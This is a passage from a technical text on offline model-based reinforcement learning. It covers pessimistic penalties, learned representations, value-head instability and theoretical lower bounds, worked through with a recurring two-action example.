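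This happens because pessimism penalises any departure from the data, so the agent learns behaviour that stays within the data for a long time. The recordings of Hopper and Walker2d stop when the robot falls, so staying within the data means staying upright. In most of these datasets, the longer recordings also have higher returns. Li and colleagues call the agent's tendency a survival instinct and the favourable pattern in the recordings a positive data bias. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately solves the constrained problem of maximising the labelled reward without leaving the data. If every good solution to that problem also does well on the true reward, the choice of labels has little effect on the agent's true performance.

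In the two-action problem, the planner's choice has little to do with the reward. With all labels set to zero and penalties of nine Hoeffding widths, $a$ scores $-0.35$ and $b$ scores $-4.9$. With negated labels, the scores are $-5.75$ and $-12.1$. The planner picks $a$ both times because $a$ is common in the data, and would do so even if $b$ were better.

The effect disappeared when the data lacked the bias. All HalfCheetah recordings have the same length, and agents trained on them with wrong labels mostly did no better than imitating the data collector. On the mixed-quality "medium-replay" data for Hopper and Walker2d, which offer many ways to survive, wrong labels generally led to worse policies than true ones. Li and colleagues prove that MOPO, MOReL, CPPO and VI-LCB share the survival instinct, but their experiments include no model-based agent. They also warn that if a bias in the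 data works against the designer's intention, even correct rewards may not produce the right behaviour.

A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the reward head works. Li and colleagues recommend retraining the agent with zero, random and negated rewards. If the score barely changes, the data and the pessimism produced it.

### Counting how often the penalty is large enough

A practitioner can test a penalty directly, provided the labels are right.

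1. Set aside whole trajectories, because errors at neighbouring steps are related.
2. Set aside a deliberately shifted set as well, such as all records from one data collector or all those at high speed, and train the ensemble without either set.
3. Fix the value function $\hat V$. For each held-out record, compare the predicted backup $\hat r+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\hat P}\hat V$ with the recorded one, $r+\gamma\hat V(s')$. In a random environment, compare averages over repeated tries of similar pairs, because a single outcome differs from even a perfect prediction.
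4. Count how often the penalty is at least as large as the error. Do this separately for each action or region, and note the largest shortfalls.

For the five-member ensemble, 500 new tries of $b$ would put the success rate near 0.4 and show that the penalty of 0.014 is too small. Counting how often the penalty bounds the error across all held-out records might not reveal this. If the penalty is valid for $a$ and the held-out records have the original proportions, it bounds the error on 99.5% of the recorded choices, but the planner picks $b$, where it fails.

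The proof for VI-LCB shows that the planner's estimate can exceed the learned policy's true value by at most $\frac1{1-\gamma}$ times the average amount by which the penalty falls short of the error along that policy's path. With $\gamma=0.9$, a shortfall of 5 on 1% of the path allows an overestimate of at most 0.5. The 1% must be a share of the learned policy's time, not of the held-out records.

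Small test sets also provide only weak evidence. Even if the penalty bounds the error throughout 20 independent trajectories, the 95% upper confidence bound on the fraction of trajectories where it fails is 14%.

The shifted set matters most when someone has tuned $\lambda$ on ordinary held-out data. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the danger with a different kind of estimator, one that reweights records to predict a policy's value. Calibration reduced the average error by 81% where the records overlapped well with the policy's behaviour, but increased it by 17% where they overlapped poorly. If a simulator is available, replaying policies that exploit the model, as Lu and colleagues did, is a harder test than any held-out set, because optimising those policies steers them towards the places where the model is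 wrong.

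## Checking the representation that the heads share

The dynamics, reward and value heads all depend on the encoder's output, and so do most uncertainty penalties. If the encoder gives two different situations the same representation, every head must make the same prediction for both, and any penalty computed from that representation will also be the same. The proof behind the elliptical penalty avoids this problem by assuming that the features are known, so it doesn't cover an agent that learns its features from the same data.

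### A guarantee for unknown features

Uehara and Sun prove a version of CPPO's theorem for low-rank MDPs, whose transition probabilities factor as

$$P^\star(s'|s,a)=\mu^\star(s')^\top\phi^\star(s,a),$$

where the learner knows neither of the $d$-dimensional functions $\mu^\star$ and $\phi^\star$. An environment with a few hidden states is one example. There, $\phi^\star$ gives the probability of each hidden state after an action, and $\mu^\star$ gives the probability that a hidden state produces a particular observation. The learner has a class $\Phi$ of candidates for $\phi^\star$ and a class $\Psi$ of candidates for $\mu^\star$, and runs CPPO on all their combinations. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every comparator satisfies

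$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\le\frac{c}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\phi^\star}\,\omega\,k\,\ln(c'|\Phi||\Psi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $C_{\phi^\star}$ is the relative condition number in the true features, and $k\le d$ is the number of feature directions in the data. The action ratio $\omega$ is the largest value of $\pi^*(a|s)/\pi_b(a|s)$, where $\pi_b$ is the policy that collected the data.

Measuring coverage in the true features is a big improvement for camera images, where a change of lighting can make the density ratio infinite. Images of the same hidden state have the same $\phi^\star$, so the lighting doesn't affect $C_{\phi^\star}$.

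CPPO still has to search over models for every policy. Uehara, Zhang and Sun (2021), in *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs*, analyse a method called REP-LCB that is closer to a deep agent. It fits $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\phi$ jointly by maximum likelihood, computes the elliptical penalty as if $\hat\phi$ were the true features, and plans in the fitted model with the penalised reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, its bound is

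$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\le\frac{c}{(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{d^4\,\bar\omega^2\,C_{\phi^\star}\ln(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $1/\bar\omega$ is the smallest probability with which the collector takes any action. The easier computation costs a lot in the bound. With $d=k=10$, $\omega=\bar\omega=10$ and $\gamma=0.9$, REP-LCB's bound asks for about a million times as many records as CPPO's, if the constants are equal.

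### How the penalty works without being valid everywhere

REP-LCB's penalty doesn't have to exceed the model's error at every state-action pair. Uehara and colleagues consider a bound that holds at every pair intractable, because the fitted and true models don't share features. Their proof instead bounds the average error within the fitted model.

Let $g(s,a)$ be the fitted model's total variation error. Starting from a pair $(s,a)$, the error that policy $\pi$ meets one step later in the fitted model is, on average,

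$$\hat\phi(s,a)^\top v,\qquad v=\sum_{s'}\hat\mu(s')\,g(s',\pi(s')).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

$$\sqrt{\hat\phi(s,a)^\top\hat\Lambda^{-1}\hat\phi(s,a)}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{v^\top\hat\Lambda v},\qquad \hat\Lambda=\lambda I+\sum_i\hat\phi_i\hat\phi_i^\top.$$

The first factor is the elliptical penalty without its multiplier, and the second is the same for all pairs. Apart from a small term from $\lambda$, the square of the second factor is the sum of the squared average errors one step after each recorded pair. Maximum likelihood keeps this sum small if the states that follow recorded pairs are common in the data and the collector took $\pi$'s actions in those states often enough. The first condition holds if the data distribution is a policy's occupancy, and the second is why $\bar\omega$ appears in the bound. The penalty at one step therefore accounts for the model's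 error at the next.

Nothing offsets the error at the first step, so it remains as a possible overestimate. If we scale values to be at most 1, it is of order $\sqrt{\bar\omega\ln(|\mathcal M|/\delta)/((1-\gamma)n)}$. In the two-action problem, the only uncertain choice is at the first step, and the collector took $b$ in 5 of 1,005 tries, so $\bar\omega=201$. Even with eleven models, $\delta=0.05$ and 10,000 records (counting the later steps of each trajectory), the term is about 1, the largest possible value. At that sample size, the theorem doesn't rule out the agent wrongly choosing $b$.

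### How a deep encoder differs

| What the theorems require | What a deep agent usually has |
|---|---|
| The classes contain the true $\phi^\star$ and $\mu^\star$ | Networks of a fixed form, whose output may be unable to represent the true next-state distribution |
| A joint maximum-likelihood fit of features and transitions | An encoder that reward, value and reconstruction losses also shape |
| Records drawn from a policy's occupancy | Logs that someone may have filtered or reweighted |
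| Bounded action ratios | Continuous actions and an actor that outputs a single action, which make the ratio infinite |
| The same features in the fitted model and the penalty (REP-LCB) | An encoder that may keep changing after the agent has computed the penalty |

Even data from several collectors can satisfy the occupancy condition, because some single randomised policy has an occupancy equal to the average of theirs. The last condition is easy to meet by freezing the encoder after the maximum-likelihood fit. The mixture of losses is harder to deal with.

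A reward loss trains the encoder to preserve what predicts the immediate reward. In the two-action problem, both actions give reward 0 at the start, so this loss doesn't train the encoder to distinguish them. A value loss preserves what predicts the current policy's value, and the encoder may discard a difference that matters only under a better policy. Uehara and colleagues cite earlier results in which the optimal value function is exactly linear in the features, yet a learner still needs exponentially many samples. The features also have to describe the transitions.

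A reconstruction loss covers the whole observation, but it weights details by their size in the image. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels, an object covering four pixels accounts for about 0.1% of the average squared error, even if hitting that object ends the episode. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) describes the latent space of DreamerV3, a widely used agent that plans with a learned model, as deliberately limited to the information needed to reconstruct the training data.

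### When the encoder merges two pairs

Suppose the environment of the two-action problem also contains a situation with an action $c$, which leads to the same two states as $b$ but succeeds 80% of the time. The data contain 1,000 tries of $c$, 800 successful, along with the usual 1,000 tries of $a$ and 5 of $b$. If the encoder gives $b$ and $c$ the same representation, the agent in effect has 1,005 records of a single pair, with 804 successes.

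The pooled success rate is 0.8 and its Hoeffding width is only 0.039, so the lower bound on the value of $b$ is $9\times(0.8-0.039)\approx6.9$. The lower bound for $a$ is 5.2, so the agent chooses $b$, which is worth 3.6, and loses 1.8, the same as it would have lost without pessimism. The penalty is correct for the pooled pair, which does not exist in the environment.

More data in the same proportions would make the agent more confident in its mistake. The width would shrink towards zero and the pooled rate would settle at 0.798, which gives a value of about 7.2. The best estimate would fall to 5.4 only if tries of $b$ made up half of the pooled records.

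The elliptical penalty fails in the same way. With multiplier $\beta$, the penalty for $b$ is $0.41\beta$ if $b$ has a feature direction to itself and $0.03\beta$ if it shares one with $c$. A partial merger is nearly as bad. If the encoder maps $c$ to $(1,0)$ and $b$ to $(1,0.1)$, the penalty is $0.10\beta$. A dynamics head with large enough weights could still separate the two representations, but most of the records of $c$ count as evidence about $b$ in the penalty. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) makes a related point about prediction: a world model can be robustly accurate if distinct encodings are more than $2m$ apart, where $m$ is a required margin, but distinctness alone does not guarantee this.

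With only the original five tries of $b$, a better loss could not have prevented the merger, because four successes in five fit the shared rate of 0.8 perfectly. With more tries, a likelihood loss would favour separating the pairs, because the shared prediction loses an average of about 0.38 in log-likelihood per try of $b$ compared with the true rate of 0.4. After fifty tries the expected difference is 19, which is easily enough to separate the pairs if the encoder can represent the distinction and the other losses don't merge them again.

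CPPO would choose correctly even with five tries. Its version space also contains models that separate $b$ from $c$ and give $b$ a success rate of 0.2, so its worst-case value for $b$ is at most 1.8. An agent with one fitted encoder has no such alternative models, so its penalty covers uncertainty about the heads but not about the representation.

We can't forbid mergers, because merging is an encoder's purpose. If $b$ and $c$ had the same dynamics, 1,005 records would justify the small penalty, but the formula gives the same penalty when their dynamics differ.

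### Why more heads do not help

Because the shared encoder maps $b$ and $c$ to the same representation, each head's prediction for $b$ equals its prediction for $c$. However many heads there are, they therefore disagree about $b$ exactly as much as they disagree about $c$, which the data cover well.

Resampling the data for each head no longer helps. Before the merger, it gave a standard deviation of about 0.18 on the five tries of $b$. After the merger, each head resamples the 1,005 pooled records and the standard deviation falls to about 0.013, so covering the error of 0.4 takes a multiplier of 32 instead of 2.2. Any multiplier that penalises $b$ also penalises $c$, so this one lowers the value of $c$ from 7.2 to 3.6, although the model was right about $c$.

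Separate encoders can help if they make different mistakes. This may be part of why Singh found five separate networks better calibrated than five heads on one trunk. But networks trained with the same losses on the same records tend to discard the same details, especially those that contribute little to any loss.

Other uncertainty estimates have the same weakness if they start from learned features. *BECAUSE* (2024) learns a representation intended to capture the causal structure of the transitions, then trains a separate energy-based model to score how uncertain each step is. When planning, it subtracts this score from the estimated return. Energy-based models work poorly with high-dimensional inputs, so the method first passes the states and actions through the learned representation. As a result, the uncertainty score can't reflect anything the representation has dropped.

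Experiments with image-based agents suggest that latent penalties are useful but insufficient. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) trained a policy with LOMPO, an offline method that plans in a latent space and penalises ensemble disagreement. Without the penalty, the policy did nothing meaningful, mainly because the agent overestimated values. Adding the penalty helped, but performance was still limited, especially in the harder setting. A safety filter trained on the same data to override risky actions was more effective than the penalty alone. This comparison doesn't establish that the encoder limited the penalty's effectiveness, since a soft penalty can also fail because its weight is too small.

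Reconstruction error can reveal some mergers because it compares the decoder's output with the actual observation. If the encoder maps an unfamiliar image to a familiar representation, the decoder reconstructs the familiar image and the error is large. *World Models for Anomaly Detection* uses this error as a measure of distance from the training data. The paper assumes without proof that large errors coincide with situations the policy can't handle. The method needs a real observation for comparison, so it can flag unfamiliar observations in deployment but can't score the imagined states of a rollout.

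### A linear value head on fixed features

A representation can preserve everything needed to express the right values and still be unsuitable for learning them. The simplest case is a frozen encoder with a linear value head, $\hat Q(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$, trained by fitted Q-iteration to evaluate a fixed policy $\pi$. Let $\phi_i$ be the features of record $i$, and let $\bar\phi_i$ be the features of its next state with the action that $\pi$ takes there. Each round fits the head to targets built from the previous weights:

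$$\theta_t=\hat\Lambda^{-1}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\phi_i\big(r_i+\gamma\bar\phi_i^\top\theta_{t-1}\big),\qquad \hat\Lambda=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\phi_i\phi_i^\top+\lambda I.$$

Suppose some weights $\theta^*$ give the true $Q^\pi$ exactly. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, derive how the error changes in each round:

$$\theta_t-\theta^*=\gamma L\,(\theta_{t-1}-\theta^*)+e,\qquad L=\hat\Lambda^{-1}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\phi_i\bar\phi_i^\top.$$

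The vector $e$ contains the sampling noise and the bias from $\lambda$, and is the same in every round. Starting from $\theta_0=0$ and applying the equation $T$ times gives

$$\theta_T-\theta^*=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(\gamma L)^t e-(\gamma L)^T\theta^*.$$

(The printed lemma has a plus sign before the last term, but this starting point makes it a minus.)

The matrix $L$ describes what one round of fitting does to an existing error. If the weights are off by $x$, the estimated value after record $i$ is off by $\bar\phi_i^\top x$. Discounting these errors by $\gamma$ and regressing them on the current features gives new weights that are off by $\gamma Lx$. If every eigenvalue of $\gamma L$ is smaller than 1 in size, old errors decay to zero. If one is larger than 1 in size, errors in the corresponding direction grow by that factor each round.

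**The two-action problem again.** Let the value head learn about $b$ through a single feature, equal to 0.36 for $b$, 1 for the state that pays 1, and 0 for the state that pays 0. The weight $\theta^*=10$ gives the correct values of 3.6, 10 and 0, so realizability holds. The data contain the five tries of $b$, four of them successful, and one record from the state that pays 1. With $\lambda=0$, each round computes

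$$\theta_t=\frac{4\times0.36\times0.9\,\theta_{t-1}+(1+0.9\,\theta_{t-1})}{5\times0.36^2+1}\approx1.33\,\theta_{t-1}+0.61.$$

Here $\gamma L\approx1.33$. After 20 rounds, $\theta$ is about 570 and the head's estimate of $b$ is about 200, although no value in the problem exceeds 10. If two of the five tries had succeeded, matching the true rate, $\gamma L$ would have been 0.94 and the weight would have converged to exactly 10. The same unlucky sample that raised the estimate of $b$ from 3.6 to 7.2 now makes it grow without limit.

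More records from the state with reward 1 would help, but slowly. Seven are enough to stop the weight from growing, though it settles at about 135. With a thousand, it settles at 10.07.

Wang and colleagues identify two conditions, each sufficient to keep the errors bounded. One is Bellman completeness for the policy being evaluated. With unlimited data, each backup then averages the errors at the next states and discounts them, so the largest error can't grow. The other is low distribution shift. In every feature direction, the average square of the next-step features must be less than $1/\gamma^2$ times that of the recorded features. With $\gamma=0.99$, the next-step average can be at most about 2% higher.

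Good coverage of the feature space isn't enough to keep errors from growing. Wang and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 features, $\gamma=0.99$ and a realizable value function, and drew the current and next features independently so that the data covered every direction. The errors still grew exponentially, though more slowly with 200 records than with 100.

*A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (Perdomo, Bartlett and colleagues, 2022) sharpens the condition using the expected version of $L$. It shows that fitted Q-iteration succeeds with enough data when all eigenvalues of $\gamma L$ are below 1 in size. If one exceeds 1, the variance grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD) instead solves for the fixed point directly and needs only that $I-\gamma L$ be invertible. If it isn't invertible,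 no method in a broad class of linear estimators can find the values, even with infinite data. With few records, LSTD can still be badly wrong. In the example with one record from the state with reward 1, it returns $\theta\approx-1.8$.

Many deep agents stabilise training by computing their targets with a slowly updated copy of the value network, called a target network. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Greenwald and Parr, 2025) shows that, for linear heads, holding the target fixed for more updates moves the algorithm from ordinary temporal difference learning towards fitted Q-iteration. Both solve the same linear equation, but neither one's convergence implies the other's. In some examples with linearly independent features, temporal difference learning converges at a small enough learning rate but fitted Q-iteration doesn't,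 so updating the target more slowly is not always safer.

### Features pre-trained on the task itself

Wang and colleagues also tested whether features from a trained network avoid these problems. They used six standard control tasks: CartPole, MountainCar and the simulated robots Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. For each task, they trained an agent online, took its final policy as the one to evaluate, and used the last hidden layer of its value network as the features. A linear head on these features should be able to represent the policy's values well, because the original network did.

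The data always included a million samples from the policy being evaluated, plus either up to two million from random behaviour or a million from one of four weaker policies. The experiments ran fitted Q-iteration and LSTD on this data, and the reported results use the $\lambda$ that performed best, which a practitioner couldn't identify without access to the environment.

Adding data generally made the estimates worse. The table gives LSTD's root mean squared error on 100 states, whose average value was about 321 for Hopper and 337 for Walker2d.

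| Random samples added | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 million | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 million | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| 2 million | 16.9 | 67.8 |

The errors of fitted Q-iteration grew exponentially in some cases when the data came from weaker policies. Wang and colleagues compared the error with the difference in value between the evaluated policy and the weaker one. The error was larger in 19 of 24 comparisons, and it exceeded 1,000 in nine of those. HalfCheetah was the exception, with errors well below the difference for all four weaker policies.

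These datasets have excellent coverage by the coefficients used for pessimistic methods. At least a third of the records come from the evaluated policy, so its density ratio is at most about 3. Adding random data keeps those records, but the regression must then also fit values at states where the features may be unsuitable. Bootstrapping feeds the resulting errors back into the targets.

These experiments date from 2021 and cover policy evaluation with frozen features and no pessimism. They show that features that can express a policy's values may still not be good enough to learn them offline. They don't measure how often a current agent fails, because its encoder keeps training along with the value head.

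### When the representation changes during training

If the encoder changes, so does $L$, and the recursion describes only one moment of training. The features can also deteriorate. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes rank collapse, in which the features use fewer and fewer directions. The usual measure is the effective rank, the number of directions needed to explain nearly all the variance of the features. Several studies found that it fell as performance declined, in both offline and online learning. But the survey also reports a thorough offline study that found this link less straightforward than people had assumed.

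Effective rank can miss the merger that matters to a pessimistic agent. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ each have their own feature direction, and the data contain 1,000, 5 and 1,000 tries of them, respectively. The direction for $b$ then accounts for 0.25% of the features' total squared size. If effective rank counts the directions needed to reach 99% of that total, it is 2 whether or not the encoder separates $b$ from $c$.

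The scale of the rewards can also change the features, even though multiplying every reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) found that larger rewards, combined with layer normalisation, activated more of the value network's units in a maze task and improved the offline agent's performance. The paper's explanation is that a larger scale makes the features distinguish more finely between actions inside and outside the data.

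In agents with a latent prediction loss, the encoder can also collapse completely, mapping everything to one point. *QQWorld* (2026) lists recent remedies, such as keeping the variance of the representations high or pushing their overall distribution towards a Gaussian. It finds that one popular Gaussian penalty barely corrects samples far in the tails, and proposes a version that does. These remedies prevent total collapse, but they constrain the distribution over the whole dataset, which hardly changes if the encoder moves the five records of $b$ onto those of $c$.

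A low latent loss can't rule out collapse, so *UWM-JEPA* (2026) freezes the encoder, trains a linear probe to predict known quantities from the representation, and scores the probe on held-out data. *MotionJEPA* (2026) uses more powerful nonlinear probes, arguing that information can be present and usable without being linearly accessible. The right probe depends on what the agent builds on the representation. A nonlinear dynamics head may be able to use information that only a nonlinear probe can recover, but a linear value head or an elliptical penalty needs that information in linear form.

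MotionJEPA's results show why each quantity needs its own probe. One variant of an earlier method encoded the moving cactus in a dinosaur game but failed completely in a golf environment with more complex motion. Of the methods compared, only MotionJEPA's kept the probe error below 0.1 for every category of feature.

Probes require someone to name the quantities that matter in advance. Without them, a practitioner can look for mergers directly by taking held-out records of a rare action, finding the records with the most similar representations, and comparing what happened next. For $b$, fifty new tries would produce about 20 successes, compared with the 40 expected from its neighbours' rate, a difference of seven standard deviations. The original five tries would not expose the merger, because their four successes match the neighbours' rate.

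## Checking the value head and the length of model rollouts

The theorems for CPPO, VI-LCB and MOPO assume exact values, so they contain no value network. In a deep agent, the value head must also be able to represent its training targets, and it must be trained on every state whose value those targets use.

If the head were a table and training updated every entry, the length of the rollouts wouldn't matter, because repeated backups of any length converge to the policy's exact value in the model. A network fits its targets only approximately. Suppose that its output stays within the range of possible values and is within $\epsilon$ of VI-LCB's penalised backup at every state-action pair. In the proof for VI-LCB, the shortfall $\iota$ then lies between $-\epsilon$ and $2\Gamma+\epsilon$, and the bound becomes

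$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi^*}}[\Gamma(s,a)]+\epsilon\Big).$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a fitting error of 0.1 adds 2 to the bound. The condition must also hold for every pair, while a training loss averages only over the pairs in the training batches.

### Why a larger value class can be worse

Jiang and Xie describe fitted Q-evaluation, which repeatedly fits a function to its own backed-up values, as the theoretical prototype of many popular deep methods. Its guarantee needs Bellman completeness. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a single function to the class can break this condition. Chen and Jiang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability*, connect this problem to the well-known instability of training with bootstrapped targets.

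The two-action problem shows how this happens. The true value function gives 3.6 to $b$, 10 to the state that pays 1 and 0 to the state that pays 0. A class that contains only this function is complete, because backing up the true values returns them unchanged. Adding a function $g$ that gives 6 to $b$ and 5 to the state that pays 0, and matches the true values everywhere else, breaks completeness. The backup of $g$ gives $0.9\times(0.4\times10+0.6\times5)=6.3$ to $b$ and $0.9\times5=4.5$ to the state that pays 0, and neither function in the class has these values. But $g$ is much closer to them than the true value function is, so with unlimited data, fitted Q-iteration that starts from $g$ selects $g$ again in every round. It therefore values $b$ at 6, prefers $b$ to $a$ and loses 1.8.

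Pessimism over a version space would prevent this agent's mistake, since the true function is also in the version space and gives $b$ the lower value. But a spurious function can also undervalue $a$. Suppose the extra function gives 3 to $a$ and 3.3 to the state that follows it, whose true values are 5.4 and 6. Its backup gives 2.97 and 3.57, so again no function in the class fits its targets better, and it stays in the version space. The lowest value of $a$ is now 3 and the lowest value of $b$ is 3.6, so the pessimistic agent picks $b$.

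### From a model class to a complete value class

For a fixed policy $\pi$, a realizable model class can generate value classes that avoid this problem. The construction comes from Chen and Jiang's earlier paper, *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019), and explains the conversion that Uehara and Sun use.

1. For each model $P$ in $\mathcal M$, compute the value function $Q_P^\pi$ that $\pi$ would have if $P$ were true. Call the set of these functions $\mathcal F$.
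2. Back up every function in $\mathcal F$ with every model in $\mathcal M$. Call the set of results $\mathcal G$.

If $\mathcal M$ contains the true dynamics, then $\mathcal F$ contains the true value function and $\mathcal G$ contains the true backup of every function in $\mathcal F$. Xie and colleagues' method needs only a small change, which is to take its candidates from $\mathcal F$ but subtract the smallest squared error achieved by any function in $\mathcal G$. Since $\mathcal G$ has at most $|\mathcal M|^2$ functions, its log-size is at most twice that of $\mathcal M$.

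Fitted Q-iteration needs more functions, because each round backs up the result of the previous one. If it starts from zero, $K$ rounds can involve any sequence of $K$ models, so the class may need $|\mathcal M|^K$ functions. When $\gamma=0.9$, it takes 66 rounds to bring the values within 0.01, which may multiply the log-size by 66.

In the two-action problem, the eleven models generate eleven value functions, which give $b$ the values 0, 0.9, 1.8 and so on up to 9 and agree everywhere else. The true backup of any of these functions gives $b$ the value 3.6, as does the true model's own value function, so $\mathcal F$ is complete by itself.

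None of this applies to a value head with its own weights, because the functions it can represent depend on its architecture and features, not on the models. The one-feature head from the previous section, whose estimates grew without limit, is an example. With weight $\theta$, it assigns $0.36\theta$ to $b$, $\theta$ to the state that pays 1 and 0 to the state that pays 0. The backup assigns $0.36\theta$ to $b$ and $1+0.9\theta$ to the state that pays 1. A single weight can produce both values only if $\theta=1+0.9\theta$, so the class contains the backup only at $\theta=10$, the correct answer. The class is therefore realizable but not complete, even though the same problem has a realizable model class with eleven members.

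An accurate dynamics head on the same encoder doesn't show that the value head is accurate either, because simple dynamics can produce complicated values. Suppose the state $s$ is a number in $[0,1)$, the next state is the fractional part of $2s$, and the reward is 1 when $s\ge 1/2$ and 0 otherwise. Two straight lines describe the dynamics exactly, and the rewards are the binary digits of $s$, one per step. The value function is the discounted sum of these digits. With $\gamma=0.9$, the tenth digit still contributes up to $0.9^9\approx0.39$, and it alternates between 0 and 1 over 1,024 intervals. A value head that smooths over those intervals gets the value wrong, however good the dynamics model is.

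### Good coverage and a correct value function are not enough

A better algorithm cannot remove the need for completeness if it has only good coverage and a class that contains the right value function. Chen and Jiang conjectured this in 2019, and Foster and colleagues proved it. They construct problems with $S$ states and two actions, where the value class has two members, one of which is the value function of every policy. The density ratio is at most 16 for every policy, not only for the comparator. Any algorithm that uses fewer than a constant times $S^{1/3}$ records still has an expected gap of at least a constant times $1/(1-\gamma)$ on one of these problems. If the states are images of 8 by 8 black-or-white pixels, $S$ is $2^{64}$ and $S^{1/3}$ is about 2.6 million.

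The construction hides one fact from the learner. At the start, action 1 leads to a state with a known reward. Action 2 leads to a random member of a secret subset of the many middle states, which Foster and colleagues call the planted states. From a planted state the agent moves on to $X$, which pays 1 for ever, or to $Y$, which pays nothing. From an unplanted state it moves on to $Z$ or to $Y$. No policy can reach an unplanted state, but the data include them. The world is one of two kinds, shown here with $\gamma=0.9$:

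| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of $X$ from a planted state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of $Z$ from an unplanted state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in $Z$ | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of every middle state | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Value of action 2 at the start | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Value of action 1 at the start | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The learner should choose action 1 in World A and action 2 in World B. The records are spread evenly over the middle states, so in both worlds 1/8 of the recorded transitions from them lead to $X$, 3/8 to $Z$ and 1/2 to $Y$. The reward in $Z$ would reveal the right action, but the data contain no records from $Z$. Good coverage does not require them because no policy can reach $Z$. The learner's only other option is to work out which states are planted from several records of the same middle state, but such repeats are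 rare in a large state space.

Checking the Bellman equation does not reveal the wrong value function because its errors cancel on average. World B's value function gives every middle state 4.5. In World A, its backup is 2.25 at planted states and 6.75 at unplanted ones, which averages 4.5. A complete class would have to contain that backup for every secret subset. With 1,000 middle states, half of them planted, its log-size would be about 690 instead of $\ln2$. The realizable model class has a similar log-size, since each model must also specify the subset. A small value class can thus belong to a problem whose dynamics and backups are very hard to learn.

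Foster and colleagues also prove a version in which the data come from a mixture of policies, so every recorded state is reachable. If the density ratios are at most $C$, the number of records must grow at least as fast as the smallest of $S^{1/3}/(\ln S)^2$, $2^{C/32}$ and $2^{1/(1-\gamma)}$. Both constructions need random transitions. With deterministic dynamics, choosing the function with the smallest squared Bellman error works under the same coverage and realizability, because the recorded next state is the only possible one. This helps somewhat with simulated robots, whose dynamics are usually deterministic, but their data rarely cover every policy.

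### An exponential lower bound for linear values

Deterministic dynamics do not help when the data cover the features but not the states. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assume that every policy's value function is linear in $d$ known features and that the data cover all feature directions equally. For episodes of $T$ steps, estimating a policy's value to within a constant error still takes on the order of $(d/2)^T$ records.

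Their construction has $d/2$ ordinary states at each step that the data cover and one special state that the data miss. The special state's feature vector is the sum of $d/2$ perpendicular unit vectors divided by $\sqrt{d/2}$. Because values are linear in the features, its value is $\sqrt{d/2}$ times that of an ordinary state under the action that leads to the next special state. This holds at every step, so an error in the last reward is multiplied by this factor $T$ times as it propagates back to the first step.

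With $d=20$ and $T=10$, the factor is $\sqrt{10}$ per step and $10^5$ in total. At the last step, the ordinary states give a reward of $+1$ or $-1$ with nearly equal probability. If the probabilities are exactly equal, the policy has value 0. If the average reward is $10^{-5}$, the policy has value 1. All other recorded rewards are the same in both cases, and detecting a bias this small takes about $10^{10}$ records. The result also applies to choosing a policy. If the first action is a choice between a certain reward of 0.5 and entering this problem, choosing well requires knowing which case holds.

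These data look good by the coefficients used for linear models, since the relative condition number at each step is at most $d$, which is 20 here. Jin and colleagues' guarantee for linear MDPs uses similar coverage and doesn't need exponentially many records, because it assumes more about the features. Linear MDPs satisfy completeness, meaning that the backup of every function is linear, whereas here only the value functions are linear. Wang, Foster and Kakade show that either completeness for the evaluated policy or low distribution shift removes the problem here. These are the same two conditions that keep errors bounded in a linear head on fixed features.

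Another approach makes assumptions about density ratios as well as values. Chen and Jiang give the learner a second class, of candidate density ratios between the optimal policy and the data. Their algorithm keeps the value functions whose average Bellman error is close to zero under every weighting in this class, picks the one with the lowest value at the start and acts greedily on it. The data need to cover only the optimal policy, and neither class has to be complete. The guarantee also requires a gap, meaning that in every state the best action beats all others by a fixed margin. Without the gap, the method still estimates the optimal value, but it can return a policy that leads to states with no data. Deep agents for robots usually fail both conditions, because they have no class of density ratios and a value head that varies continuously with the action can't have a margin between the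 best action and its neighbours.

### What simulation makes possible, and how long it has to run

The lower bounds concern learners that only have recorded transitions. Wang, Foster and Kakade note that with linear values, a polynomial number of samples is enough if the learner can run the policy and use the observed returns as regression targets. An offline learner can't run new policies in the real environment, but it can run them in its learned model. A full-length rollout gives the value head a target that contains no value estimate, so the head doesn't need completeness and only has to represent the policy's value in that model.

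Short rollouts give up this advantage, and we can calculate how much. Suppose a planner has a valid error estimate $u$, as in MOPO's theorem, and scores each policy from the start state. It adds up $H$ simulated steps of penalised reward and then adds $\gamma^H\hat v(\hat s_H)$, where $\hat v$ is any fixed function of the last simulated state. To bound the error, compare this score with a world that follows the learned model for $H$ steps and the true dynamics afterwards. MOPO's argument then gives

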